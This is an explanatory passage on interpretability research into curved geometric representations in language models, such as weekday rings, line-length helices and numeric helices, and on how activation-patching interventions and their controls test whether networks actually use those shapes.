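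These high values are weaker evidence than they seem. For some sources, beliefs and next-letter probabilities carry the same information, so a probe can't show which of them the model represents. But for two of the four families, the activations predicted beliefs better than the true next-letter probabilities could. The researchers also gave the models simplified sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before it. For most families, probes still predicted beliefs computed from the last 20 letters surprisingly well, which suggests information about recent letters accounts for part of the result.

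Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief in the activations at the last ten positions. This moved the models' predictions toward those implied by the new belief, and it worked best in the last third of the layers. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. However, changing a belief usually changes the next-letter probabilities it implies. The researchers also changed beliefs without changing those probabilities. Later layers retained the change, but the paper leaves open whether it affects predictions further ahead.

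A model's predictions can also adjust when the data changes partway through a prompt. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of their random numbers from 300 to 700 mid-prompt, the mean of Llama's predictions adjusted quickly. The predicted spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to the true value.

Evidence from ordinary prose is weaker. Jerpelea's student model had to infer the hidden state from natural-looking text, and a linear probe recovered an ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The control model reached 0.41 on the same text, so most of the probe's accuracy came from recognizing the eight states and only a little from knowing which state tends to follow which. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for belief states in a pretrained language model without planting anything in the text, and describes its findings as preliminary.

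### Shapes that follow the prompt

A prompt can also override an order that a model learned from its training text. In *Context is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the usual order of the months no longer applied and gave them a scrambled one. For each month, they averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt. They then computed the rank correlation between distances in activation space and distances around a ring. In Gemma-31B, the correlation was 0.81 for a ring in the scrambled order and 0.05 for one in calendar order. The results for hours of the clock and days of the week were similar.

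The type of question could have produced this ring, because many prompts asked what comes one to six steps after a given month. Even if the activations contained only the answers, the averages for two neighboring months would be similar because they would share five of their six answers. But the ring also appeared when David and Fomin analyzed each number of steps separately, and the new order still dominated when the prompt only mentioned an item or asked for a short story.

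The prompt can change the type of shape too. David and Fomin arranged unrelated nouns such as "apple", "river" and "chair" in a family tree. In Gemma-31B, distances between the nouns' activations correlated with their depth in the tree, at about 0.9 for a small tree and 0.73 for one with 31 nouns. Listing the parent–child links in random order, so that siblings no longer appeared together, hardly changed this. The tree can't have come from the training text, because the nouns had no such relationship before the prompt.

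The learned calendar order remains in the model, however. At the token for a day's name, the activations still followed the calendar, and the new order appeared only toward the end of the sentence. Smaller models often kept the old order or formed no clear new one. In an earlier experiment that David and Fomin cite, other researchers taught a model a new order through examples instead of a stated rule, and the calendar order still dominated the leading principal components.

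David and Fomin also copied the activation of one weekday onto another's position. In every trial, Gemma-31B then named the day after the copied one, using the scrambled order if the prompt had imposed it and the calendar order otherwise. The model evidently combines the day's identity with whichever order applies. It could do so by finding the day in the prompt's list and reading the next entry, which would not require a ring. So David and Fomin say the experiment doesn't identify which direction in activation space carries the effect.

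### What inheritance from text implies

If word vectors have the same shape as the network's activations, the training text is enough to explain it. The shape is not an artifact, but its presence is not evidence that the network computes with it. For example, to predict "snow" in a sentence about December, a model has to learn which words go with which season, and learning this can be enough to arrange the months in a circle.

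Belief states and imposed orders support a stronger conclusion. The network has to combine many tokens to produce them, so they are evidence of computation in the layers before the activation. They don't show whether later layers use the result as a position on that shape, as the transformer with hand-chosen weights illustrates.

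## Test whether the network uses the geometry

To find out whether later layers use a shape, researchers change activations while the network runs and watch the output. This test can mislead, because the output can change as predicted even when the later layers don't use the shape. Take the small network that adds x and y after training only on points of a circle, and suppose the circle has radius 5 and the hidden layer simply holds (x, y). Setting both coordinates to zero makes the output 0 for every input, so the plane of the circle matters. Replacing (3, 4) with (4, −3) changes the output from 7 to 1, the correct sum for the new point. Sliding the point around the circle makes the output rise and fall in a wave that we can calculate in advance.

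The network uses only the diagonal direction in the plane, even though all of this also fits the false claim that it uses the circle. The output stays at 7 when we move the point from (3, 4) to (1, 6), which lies outside the circle, and when we replace it with (3.5, 3.5), which keeps only the part along the diagonal. An intervention therefore has to distinguish the proposed geometry from simpler ones that fit the same results.

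### Four tests and their controls

The tests below run from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What success shows | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Erase a subspace | Something in the subspace matters | Erase other subspaces with as much variance, and check that unrelated predictions survive |
| Swap a value between inputs | The subspace can carry that value | Swap between inputs with the same value, and swap the whole activation for comparison |
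| Move along the shape | Positions between the known values also have an effect | Take a straight path, or an equally large step off the shape |
| Predict the result of each move in advance | The account of the computation is at least roughly right | Compare a simpler shape, or the same shape with its values in shuffled order |

A null result from erasing is hard to interpret, because other parts of a network can take over when one part is missing.

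Swapping, or activation patching, starts with two inputs, A and B. The researcher runs the network on A and stores its activation, then runs it on B and replaces only the component along a direction v of length one:

h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v.

The components perpendicular to v keep their values from B. If v carries the concept that distinguishes A from B, the output should change to match A's value for that concept.

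For the third test, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* moves Llama-3.1-8B's activations gradually from the average for one value of a concept to the average for another, such as from one temperature to another or from Wednesday to Thursday. The output probabilities change smoothly and predictably. Smoothness alone is weak evidence, since a transformer's output probabilities change continuously along any path. The evidence is stronger if the intermediate values appear in the right order and a path off the curve does worse. A small step that doesn't change the output is also weak evidence against a shape, because real activations in GPT-2 are surrounded by plateaus where small changes have little effect.

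### How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line

A curve that represents the number of characters in a line has passed all four tests. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, and a model continuing one has to predict the next line break. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how many characters the line already contains, how wide the lines are and whether the next word fits. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability.

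A linear probe predicted the character count from the activations after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, but such a probe can succeed even when the counts lie on a curve. The team averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a twisting curve. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance between the averages, and the curve looked like a helix in the first three.

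The team first erased the leading components of this curve in one early layer. This hurt predictions much more than erasing random subspaces of the same dimension, but only where the next token was a line break. Random subspaces usually contain less variance, but if removing more variance were enough to explain the damage, predictions of ordinary words should have suffered too.

They then changed the count. Their main example has lines of up to 50 characters, and its last line stops at "also called", after 42 characters. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with the space before it and the period after it. Only eight remain, so the model predicts a line break. To make the model act as if the line contained c characters, the team replaced the activation h with

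h − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ_c is the average activation for count c. They did this in three adjacent early layers, and adjusted the preceding token to match. If the curve carries the count, values of 40 or less should make room for the word. The substitution did control whether the model broke the line, and making it only within the six dimensions was enough.

The network's weights show why a curve is useful here. An attention head has to detect when the count i comes close to the line width k, and it can only compare them through an inner product. If each were a position on a straight line, the inner product would be proportional to i · k, which grows with both numbers and has no peak where they nearly match. Suppose instead that both lie on a circle, at angles αi and αk. If the head rotates the count forward by αε, the inner product becomes

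cos(α(k − i − ε)),

which peaks when exactly ε characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real, more complicated curves. In the residual stream, probe directions for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head's query and key matrices, the cosine was close to 1 for counts slightly below the width. Another head in the same layer, chosen at random, showed almost no such pattern.

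One of these heads responded similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters. Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that other heads would have different offsets, and that the heads' combined output would separate all the distances. This output lies on a second curve, in a plane that held 92% of the variance. Erasing or changing the model's position in this plane also altered its line breaks. Near the end of the network, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When applied to individual cases, that boundary ranked a true line break above a position without one 91% of the time.

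The last prediction could be tested by changing the text instead of the activations. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to the characters "@@", which mark sections in listings of code changes, so the account predicted that putting "@@" into ordinary prose would disturb the count. Inserting it into the aluminum example without changing the line's length did disrupt the predicted line break. Gurnee and colleagues also inserted 180 different pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect, but a few, mostly pairs that occur in code, substantially disrupted the prediction. The size of the disruption correlated with how much the counting heads attended to the inserted characters. Because these experiments didn't edit the activations, an artificial internal state can't explain the results.

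Some of the computation remains unexplained, including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines and how it handles words that span several tokens.

### A cleaner curve that barely helps

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay et al., 2026) found a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 5, three principal components held 96.8% of the variance between the average activations for different counts. Erasing those three dimensions greatly increased the model's line-breaking error at every width tested, while erasing a random three-dimensional subspace had no effect. Because the random subspace contained so little variance, this comparison is weaker than the one in Haiku.

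They also tested whether a more regular curve would make the model better at the task. The original model missed the correct position of a line break by 13.5 characters on average, and an ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variance of individual activations in the three dimensions. The team then trained two small additions to the model's weights. The first learned from correct line breaks and reduced the error to 4.6 characters. The second learned only to bring the activations closer to an ideal helix, without any correct answers. It raised the helix's share of the variance to 93% and reduced the error to 7.3 characters.

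The helix matters for line breaks in Llama, but its irregularities explain few of the model's errors. When the team copied just the helix coordinates from either improved model into the original, the error fell only to 12.9. The result was similar for questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Training raised accuracy from 36.3% to 72–73%, while copying the improved circles raised it only to 37.3%. Copying other low-dimensional parts of the activations recovered much more of the gain in both tasks. So training toward the ideal shape must have improved the model partly by changing something outside that shape.

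### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested a proposed shape against rival shapes. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), they studied three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They described the activation at a number a as a linear function of nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

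A generalized helix places numbers along a line and also around circles, one for each value of T. Each circle repeats every T numbers, so a number's position on the circle for T = 10 gives its last digit.

A fit that describes the activations well might still leave out information the model uses. To test this, the researchers ran the model on a different sum, replaced the activation of the first number with the fitted point for a, and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose. For comparison, they also inserted the full activation, its first nine principal components, the circles without the line, or a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives each fit's best result over all layers of GPT-J, on addition and five other tasks, as a percentage of the best result for the full activation. A value above 100% means the fit raised the score more than the full activation did.

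| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a · 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of a after division by 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix came closest to reproducing the full activation's effect, recovering more than twice as much of it as the polynomial did. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so having nine adjustable terms does not explain the result. Erasing the helix dimensions harmed addition about as much as erasing the whole activation. Most of the helix's effect came from the circles, since leaving out the line reduced it only slightly.

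The helix did worse than PCA on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. On division, it did no better than the polynomial. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the activations may contain further structure that the model uses for other tasks.

They also propose that the models add by rotating, as on a clock. On the circle for T = 10, the number 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. These angles add up to 432°, or one full turn plus 72°, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. At some layers, a helix for a + b with nine parameters fitted the activations at the last token of the prompt better than a 27-dimensional PCA. In GPT-J, they traced the steps to attention heads that move the two helices to the last token and MLPs that form the answer.

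The helix at the last token is stronger evidence for how the model represents the answer than for how it computes it. The helix would fit equally well if the model found the sum some other way and then represented it like any other number. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite earlier work that attributes arithmetic in language models to many neurons, each implementing a rule of thumb.

### Comparison along a line

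A network can use less of the geometry on a different task. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The activations for the numbers lay on a curve, but swapping values along a single direction in layer 13 was enough to change the answer.

The team followed the computation from there. One attention head copies the first number's value to the position of the second, where the two values lie along nearly perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂:

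x = v₁ f₁(y₁) + v₂ f₂(y₂).

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, and f₁ and f₂ turn them into positions along the directions. A straight line in this plane separates cases where the first number is larger from cases where the second is larger. Six neurons in the next MLP compare the numbers within limited ranges, and six in the MLP after that combine the results. Preventing these twelve neurons from responding to a swap greatly weakened the swap's effect.

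The swaps also showed that the direction controls which position the model treats as holding the larger number, not the number itself. Copying activations from the prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10 made the model answer 3, not 60, because the swap changed the position and the model then read the number there from the prompt. Counting changed answers alone would not have shown this.

Hindupur and colleagues say they have shown that the linear directions are sufficient, not necessary, so the model might still solve the task another way without them. But the result does show that a curve in the activations and a successful intervention in the same layer are not enough to conclude that the model uses the curve. The result also holds only for the task tested, since addition and comparison can use different parts of a number's representation.

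### A swap that creates its own effect

When no principal component worked, Hindupur and colleagues turned to distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which swaps give the desired outputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how such a search can succeed without finding anything the network uses.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the rest of the network reads only the second. Inputs A and B have the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The first coordinate distinguishes them, but nothing reads it. The second could change the output, but it is 0 for both. Now swap along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the projections is √2, so the formula above adds √2 · v = (1, 1) to B's activation:

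(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, a value that neither input produced, and the output changes. The swap has turned a difference in the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the output, into a change in the second, which does. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant.

The hidden layers of MLPs have many disconnected directions because they have more coordinates than the residual stream they write to. In the Qwen model above, each MLP has 18,944 hidden neurons and writes to 3,584 coordinates, so at least 15,360 mutually perpendicular directions in the hidden layer have no effect on what the MLP writes.

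Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in a task where a language model has to work out which of two people received something. Using DAS, they identified a direction in an MLP that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributed almost nothing to the task. Their checks of the surrounding mechanism supported a different direction for the same information, and they consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to the illusion. They also showed that editing a model's weights can change a fact in its answers through a dormant direction, even if those weights didn't store the fact.

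*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) recounts a reply from Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who argued that a swap isn't necessarily misleading because it includes a disconnected direction. To see why, suppose we change the example so that A is (1, 1) and B is (−1, −1), with the network still reading only the second coordinate. The concept now varies along the diagonal, and half of the diagonal's squared length lies in the disconnected coordinate. Swapping along it turns B's activation into (1, 1), which is A's activation. A disconnected component therefore doesn't prove that a swap is misleading, but it is a reason to check further. We can do this by removing that component from v and repeating the swap. The output still changes in this second example, but not in the first, where A and B have the same value in the coordinate that the network reads.

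### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Researchers can also apply an invertible map to the activations, swap one of the resulting coordinates between two inputs, and map back. In causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, a network implements an algorithm if such swaps always change the network's output in the same way as the corresponding swaps in the algorithm change the algorithm's output.

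If the map is unrestricted, the test can succeed regardless of how the network computes. Sutter and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, with arbitrary nonlinear invertible maps, any network matches any algorithm, roughly because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. If every input has its own activation, the map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's intermediate value and, after the swap, return an activation that leads the network to the required answer. This problem matters for curved representations because they seem to call for nonlinear maps.

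### Parasite features

Requiring the map to be linear does not fully solve the problem. Sutter and colleagues define a parasite feature as a false match that combines two unrelated directions. The first can be read because activations along it vary with the input, and editing activations along the second changes the output.

Their main example is a false grammatical rule, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". Imagine a language model in which one coordinate contains the subject's gender, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and nothing in the rest of the model reads it. A second coordinate contains number, −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and determines the verb:

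| Subject | Activation | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| The man next to the counter | (−1, −1) | is |
| The woman next to the counter | (1, −1) | is |
| The women next to the counter | (1, 1) | are |

A linear map can read along one vector r and write along a different vector w, as long as r · w = 1. A swap then changes the activation to

h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w.

Let r = (1, 0), which reads gender, and w = (1, 1), which writes to both coordinates. With the man as the base and the woman as the source, the result is

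(−1, −1) + 2 · (1, 1) = (1, 1),

and the model continues with "are". With the roles reversed, the result is (−1, −3), and the model continues with "is". These swaps seem to confirm that gender controls the verb, although the unmodified model writes "is" after both subjects.

A rotation has less freedom because it has to read and write along the same vector. Using the diagonal for both would move the man's activation only to (0, 0), on the boundary between the two verbs. But if the genders were at −2 and 2, the same rotation would move it to (0, 1), and the network would output the plural verb. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the second direction reliably controls the output and the groups are far enough apart along the first direction, relative to the variation within each group. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

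They then looked for parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates. In the first experiment, they trained this map on sentences given to Pythia-1b so that swapping the subject's gender would change whether the verb was singular or plural. On new sentences, the swaps strongly shifted the probabilities of singular and plural verbs as intended, and did so more than swaps that used a rotation alone.

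The second experiment tested a plausible rule. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy, and it could do so by storing whether the last digits produce a carry. They do in 27 + 64, but not in 18 + 11. If the model uses this rule, copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had not produced this change, but the more flexible map did.

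Sutter and colleagues used three diagnostics to argue that this success was spurious:

- They moved activations to points all over the two-dimensional plane that the map had found and recorded the output at each point. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 only along the other. Ordinary activations all lay in the region where the answer stayed the same. For a genuine feature, the link between a singular or plural subject and its verb, each group of activations lay in the region that produced its own output.
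- They erased the plane. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the unmodified model and an average of 99.12% after erasing random planes. If addition depended on this plane, accuracy should have dropped much further, although the researchers note that other parts of the model might have compensated.
- They trained the same kind of map to make a carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number, so success with 10 was no evidence of a special link to the tens digit.

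Llama may still have a variable for the carry, perhaps one it represents nonlinearly. The diagnostics rule out only the variable that the swaps seemed to reveal. The first diagnostic can also test a proposed curve, by showing whether the ordinary activations for each value lie where the network produces the matching output.

### On and off the manifold

In the example of the disconnected coordinate, the swap produced (0, 1), far from either input's activation. Checking whether ordinary inputs produce similar activations could detect that problem. The same check would miss the parasite feature, because (1, 1) is exactly the activation for "the women", even though ordinary processing never produces it the way the swap does. Keeping activations on the manifold therefore makes a test more realistic, but it doesn't show that the network itself connects the two directions.

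At any point on a smooth manifold, the tangent space contains the directions in which a very small step stays on the manifold. The normal space contains all the directions perpendicular to those, and a step in any of them leaves the manifold. On the loop of seasons, a step from spring toward summer starts in a tangent direction, while the straight path from spring to autumn starts in a normal direction.

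Mackey and colleagues also split the activation vector into a tangent and a normal component, which is different from taking a step. If a concept has its own direction c and the activation is ac, then changing the scalar a moves the activation along c, so the whole activation lies in its tangent space. On a circle centered on the origin, the activation r(cos θ, sin θ) is perpendicular to the tangent direction (−sin θ, cos θ), so the whole activation is normal. If an activation is the sum of a straight part and a circular part, projecting it onto the tangent space should keep the straight part and remove the circular one.

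They tested this on their network that adds numbers modulo 53. The network also had to reproduce a list of eight numbers, most of them zero, which it represents along straight directions. To find the tangent space, they calculated how small changes to the inputs would move the activation. Keeping only the tangent component preserved the list almost perfectly but reduced addition to chance accuracy. Keeping only the normal component preserved addition but made the reproduced list much less accurate. Estimating the tangent space from each activation's nearest neighbors gave a noisier separation.

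This is convincing evidence that the two tasks depend on different parts of the activation, but the intervention is still a form of erasing. Removing the circular part moves the activation to the center of both circles, where no number lies, and does not test whether the network adds by moving around them. The example is also unusually favorable because the network has enough dimensions to keep the two tasks apart and its circles are almost perfectly centered on the origin. Other curves can have a tangent component of their own, so the method would separate them less cleanly.

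Mackey and colleagues got mixed results in large language models when they used a linear readout to translate each component into likely words. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the tangent component was at least as informative as the full activation on all six sets of tests. On arithmetic, however, the normal component did better than the full activation in OLMo-2 7B, and each component alone did worse than the full activation in LLaMA-3.2 3B. Such a readout can also depend on how the network responds off the manifold, which ordinary inputs can't be used to check.

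## A worked example: the ring of weekdays

The best-known curved representation in language models is the ring of weekdays, in which the activations for Monday to Sunday lie in calendar order around a loop. Enough researchers have studied it that we can apply all nine checks. The calendar order passes them. Two further claims, that positions between the days mean something and that models count days by moving around the ring, are much less well supported.

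### From dictionary directions to a circle

Engels and colleagues found the ring by searching SAE dictionaries. They sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity. For each cluster, they reconstructed activations using only its directions, then applied PCA. They inspected about 500 clusters by eye in GPT-2 and about 2,000 in Mistral 7B. In one cluster from each model, the weekdays formed a circle in the second and third components. The first component reflected how strongly the cluster was active, and in GPT-2 the circle widened along it, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

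They then tested whether models use the circle. The prompts were sums such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every starting day and additions of one to seven days. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. At the token for the starting day, the researchers fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to a circle on which the days are evenly spaced. To change Monday to Thursday, they put the activation at Thursday's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about Thursday.

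Later layers can therefore identify the day in the prompt from the circle alone. Because the researchers used the day labels to fit the map, the resulting plane might have worked only where they fitted it. But the plane from the SAE cluster, which they found without labels, did nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral, it raised the intended answer's score 2.0 above the original answer's on average, compared with 2.6 for the fitted plane. When they applied both planes at layer 6 without refitting, the SAE plane still gave a margin of 2.3, while the fitted plane had no effect.

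Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle. The answer followed the angle, and they concluded that the angle encodes the day. But the answer could follow the angle without a continuous ring. If later layers only find the nearest of seven days, the plane divides into seven wedges, and the angle determines which wedge a point is in.

### The first eight checks

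**Coordinates.** The calendar order passes this check because it doesn't depend on the choice of inner product. The angles of 44° to 60° that Gupta and colleagues measured between neighboring days in Llama-3.1-8B fail it, because a different inner product would give different angles.

**Dominant dimensions and scale.** Context shifts the activations a lot. Gupta and colleagues collected 32,799 web excerpts that end in a weekday and projected the final activations onto the ring's plane. Activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their average, while the averages of neighboring days were only 0.90 radii apart. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions from each. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and seven separate clusters appeared. The preceding text evidently moves all seven days together,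 so the ring passes this test once we center the activations within each context.

In sentences such as "It was 9:00 on Monday", the main direction for clock time makes an angle of 88° with the weekday plane. This is not evidence that the model represents the two separately, because a random direction in a space with 4,096 coordinates typically makes an angle of about 89° with any given plane. The researchers also took the weekday plane from the second and third principal components, which are perpendicular by definition to the first, and the first reflects almost entirely clock time.

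**Plotting method.** PCA did not create the calendar order. Gupta and colleagues confirmed in the full activation space that the shortest closed tour through the seven averages visits the days in that order. There are 360 possible tours, so this would rarely happen by chance. The roundness is weaker evidence of meaningful geometry, since any closed sequence whose neighbors resemble each other looks round in PCA.

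**Dimension, curvature and holes.** A smooth closed curve can pass through any seven points, so the seven weekday averages can't show that the points between them are part of the representation. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) defines a representation manifold as the image of a concept under a continuous, one-to-one map. If the concept is a list of seven names, any seven distinct points meet this definition, but if it is time within the week, the points between Monday and Tuesday must also represent the times between them.

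**Random and untrained baselines.** The order of the weekdays passes this check. Each weekday is a single token in the models Gupta and colleagues studied, so an untrained copy would give the days seven unrelated random vectors, and every order would be equally likely. The order is also very unlikely to be a chance find from searching some 2,500 clusters, because few clusters contain a cyclic concept at all and the same search found the twelve months in order too.

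**Other networks.** The ring appears in GPT-2, Mistral and Llama models. This claim is only about the order of the days, so testing it doesn't require a similarity score whose chance level depends on width. GPT-2 has the ring but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday sums, one more than guessing would give, so a model can have the ring without being able to count days.

Word counts alone can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle, so the ring probably comes from the training text. Only interventions can show whether a model also uses the ring, and for what.

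### A curve through seven averages

Wurgaft and colleagues provide the main evidence that the whole ring matters, not just seven points on it. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation in layer 28 of 32 at the last token, where the model is about to answer. They averaged the activations of all questions with the same correct answer, then fitted a periodic cubic spline to the seven averages. The spline is a smooth closed curve that passes exactly through every average and interpolates between them.

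They built a second curve from the model's behavior. For each answer, they averaged the probability of each of the seven days and the total probability of all other words. They then took the square root of each average, which turns a standard measure of the difference between distributions into ordinary distance. Finally, they again fitted a closed curve. Most of the probability was on the right day and much of the rest was on its neighbors, so this curve also followed the order of the week.

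Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, while straight-line distances between the same activations had a correlation of 0.89 with distances along the behavior curve. The 0.99 mainly shows that the days have the same order and similar spacing in both spaces. If the days were evenly spaced in the same order on two perfect circles, distances along the curves would have a correlation of 1, whatever network produced them. The comparison also included only seven averages, and the other 84 points were interpolated, four between each pair of days.

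The steering experiments are more informative. The researchers moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On a straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbors. Near the middle of straight paths, words that weren't possible answers sometimes had more total probability than any single answer. The outputs' total deviation from the behavior curve was 0.34 for curved paths and 0.93 for straight ones.

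Part of this result was bound to happen because the curve passes through Tuesday's average. That average comes from activations that were about to produce "Tuesday", and only a few layers remain to change the output. Steering along the curve also changed only the 64 leading principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while straight steering replaced the whole activation. Some of the damage on the straight path may come from losing the rest of the prompt's activation.

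Wurgaft and colleagues avoided the first problem by running the test in reverse. They chose a path along the behavior curve and used an optimizer to look for activations that produce it, starting from a straight line. The resulting paths bent toward the activation curve, which accounted for 77% of their variance, compared with 42% for the straight line. Following the activation curve is therefore a good way to get natural-looking outputs at this layer. But the target outputs also came from a fitted curve, so the test doesn't show that the model itself ever produces the activations in between.

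### Steps between the days

Gupta and colleagues tested the spaces between the days directly. They used sentences that don't ask for a weekday, such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They steered at the day's name in layer 2 and measured the effect at the final period. If the sentence's own day has the average c and σ(u) is a point on the fitted curve, the new activation is

h − c + σ(u).

Moving u around the ring at a constant speed hardly changed the output near each day but changed it quickly between days, like a staircase with seven steps. This contrast became stronger from layer to layer.

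They also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28, for points on, inside and outside the ring. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, and these extended inward and outward like spokes. The table shows how many times as sensitive the models were between days as at them:

| Direction of the tiny change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
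| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Toward or away from the center | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, perpendicular to the ring's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The researchers interpret low sensitivity as a sign of ordinary activations, because earlier work found plateaus around such activations. They acknowledge that nobody knows exactly what causes plateaus or how reliable the sign is. In GPT-2 XL, the pattern is weak and appears only along the ring. The staircase could arise partly because the vocabulary has seven words for days and none between them. But when the researchers excluded all weekday tokens from the output, seven smaller peaks remained.

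Even a perfect staircase would show only how later layers use the ring, because a model could store a continuous time on the ring and then round it to the nearest day. The aim of the next experiments was therefore to find inputs that put activations between the days.

Time of day is the obvious candidate. Engels and colleagues reported that in Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" shifts the activation toward Monday and "very late on Tuesday" shifts it toward Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama, but of at most 6.3°. If position on the ring tracked time through the week, each day would span about 51°, and late evening would lie roughly 25° from the day's average. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size to those in Llama.

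They then tested whether the shift has an effect, using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day's activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They also took the average difference between late and early activations, removed its component along the ring and scaled it to the same size as the first change. Adding this made the predicted time 1.1 hours later, and subtracting it made it 1.8 hours earlier. The model represents the time of day, but not by position on the ring. This is the clearest result in the study, because the second intervention shows that a change of this size can affect the predicted hour.

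The space between two days could instead represent uncertainty about which one is meant. To test this, the researchers wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five degrees of preference. As the preference became more even, the activations moved toward the center of the ring, and at an even split their radius was 21–27% smaller. But each activation stayed close to the spoke of one day or the other. The average of all the activations for an even split would therefore lie between the spokes, where there are few activations. The evidence is weakest for neighboring days, the most important case, because their spokes are too close together to separate the two groups cleanly.

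Ordinary text did not fill the gaps between days either. In the web excerpts, context moved the whole ring, and hardly any systematic rotation remained after centering. Engels and colleagues did find that in Mistral, the word "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday. But "weekend" means both days together, and averaging their vectors would put it there even without a continuous scale of time.

The gaps are unsurprising at the start of the network. Schulte and Rügamer point out that token embeddings are separate points and that smooth interpolation between words has no natural meaning. Later layers could fill the gaps by adding information from the context, but the experiments on time of day, uncertainty and web text suggest that they mostly don't for weekdays.

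### Two rings in the same model

Steering at layer 28 gives a smooth change and steering at layer 2 gives steps, but the two results are compatible. The two teams used different prompts, so Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on the questions Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Steering at the day's name in layer 2 still gave steps, and steering at the last token in layer 28 still gave a smooth change. The difference therefore comes from where the researchers intervene, not from the wording of the prompts.

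The weekdays form two rings. The one at the day's name represents the day in the question, and the one at the last token represents the answer. Steering the first ring produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but the success rate fell to zero by layer 22. Steering the second never worked before layer 18 and worked 83% of the time at layer 31. If a change at layer 2 puts the activation between two days, more than twenty later layers can still move it to one day or the other. Little processing remains after layer 28, so mixing two activations there gives a mixture of two answers.

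The probability of each day thus changes smoothly at layer 28. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday makes both answers likely, but it doesn't represent Monday at midnight. The teams also partly agree about uncertainty. When Wurgaft and colleagues asked the larger Llama 3.1 70B about longer intervals, up to 20 days, its answers became less certain. The average activations for longer intervals formed more rings, stacked roughly like a cylinder. Greater uncertainty moved activations from one ring to another rather than into the gaps between days.

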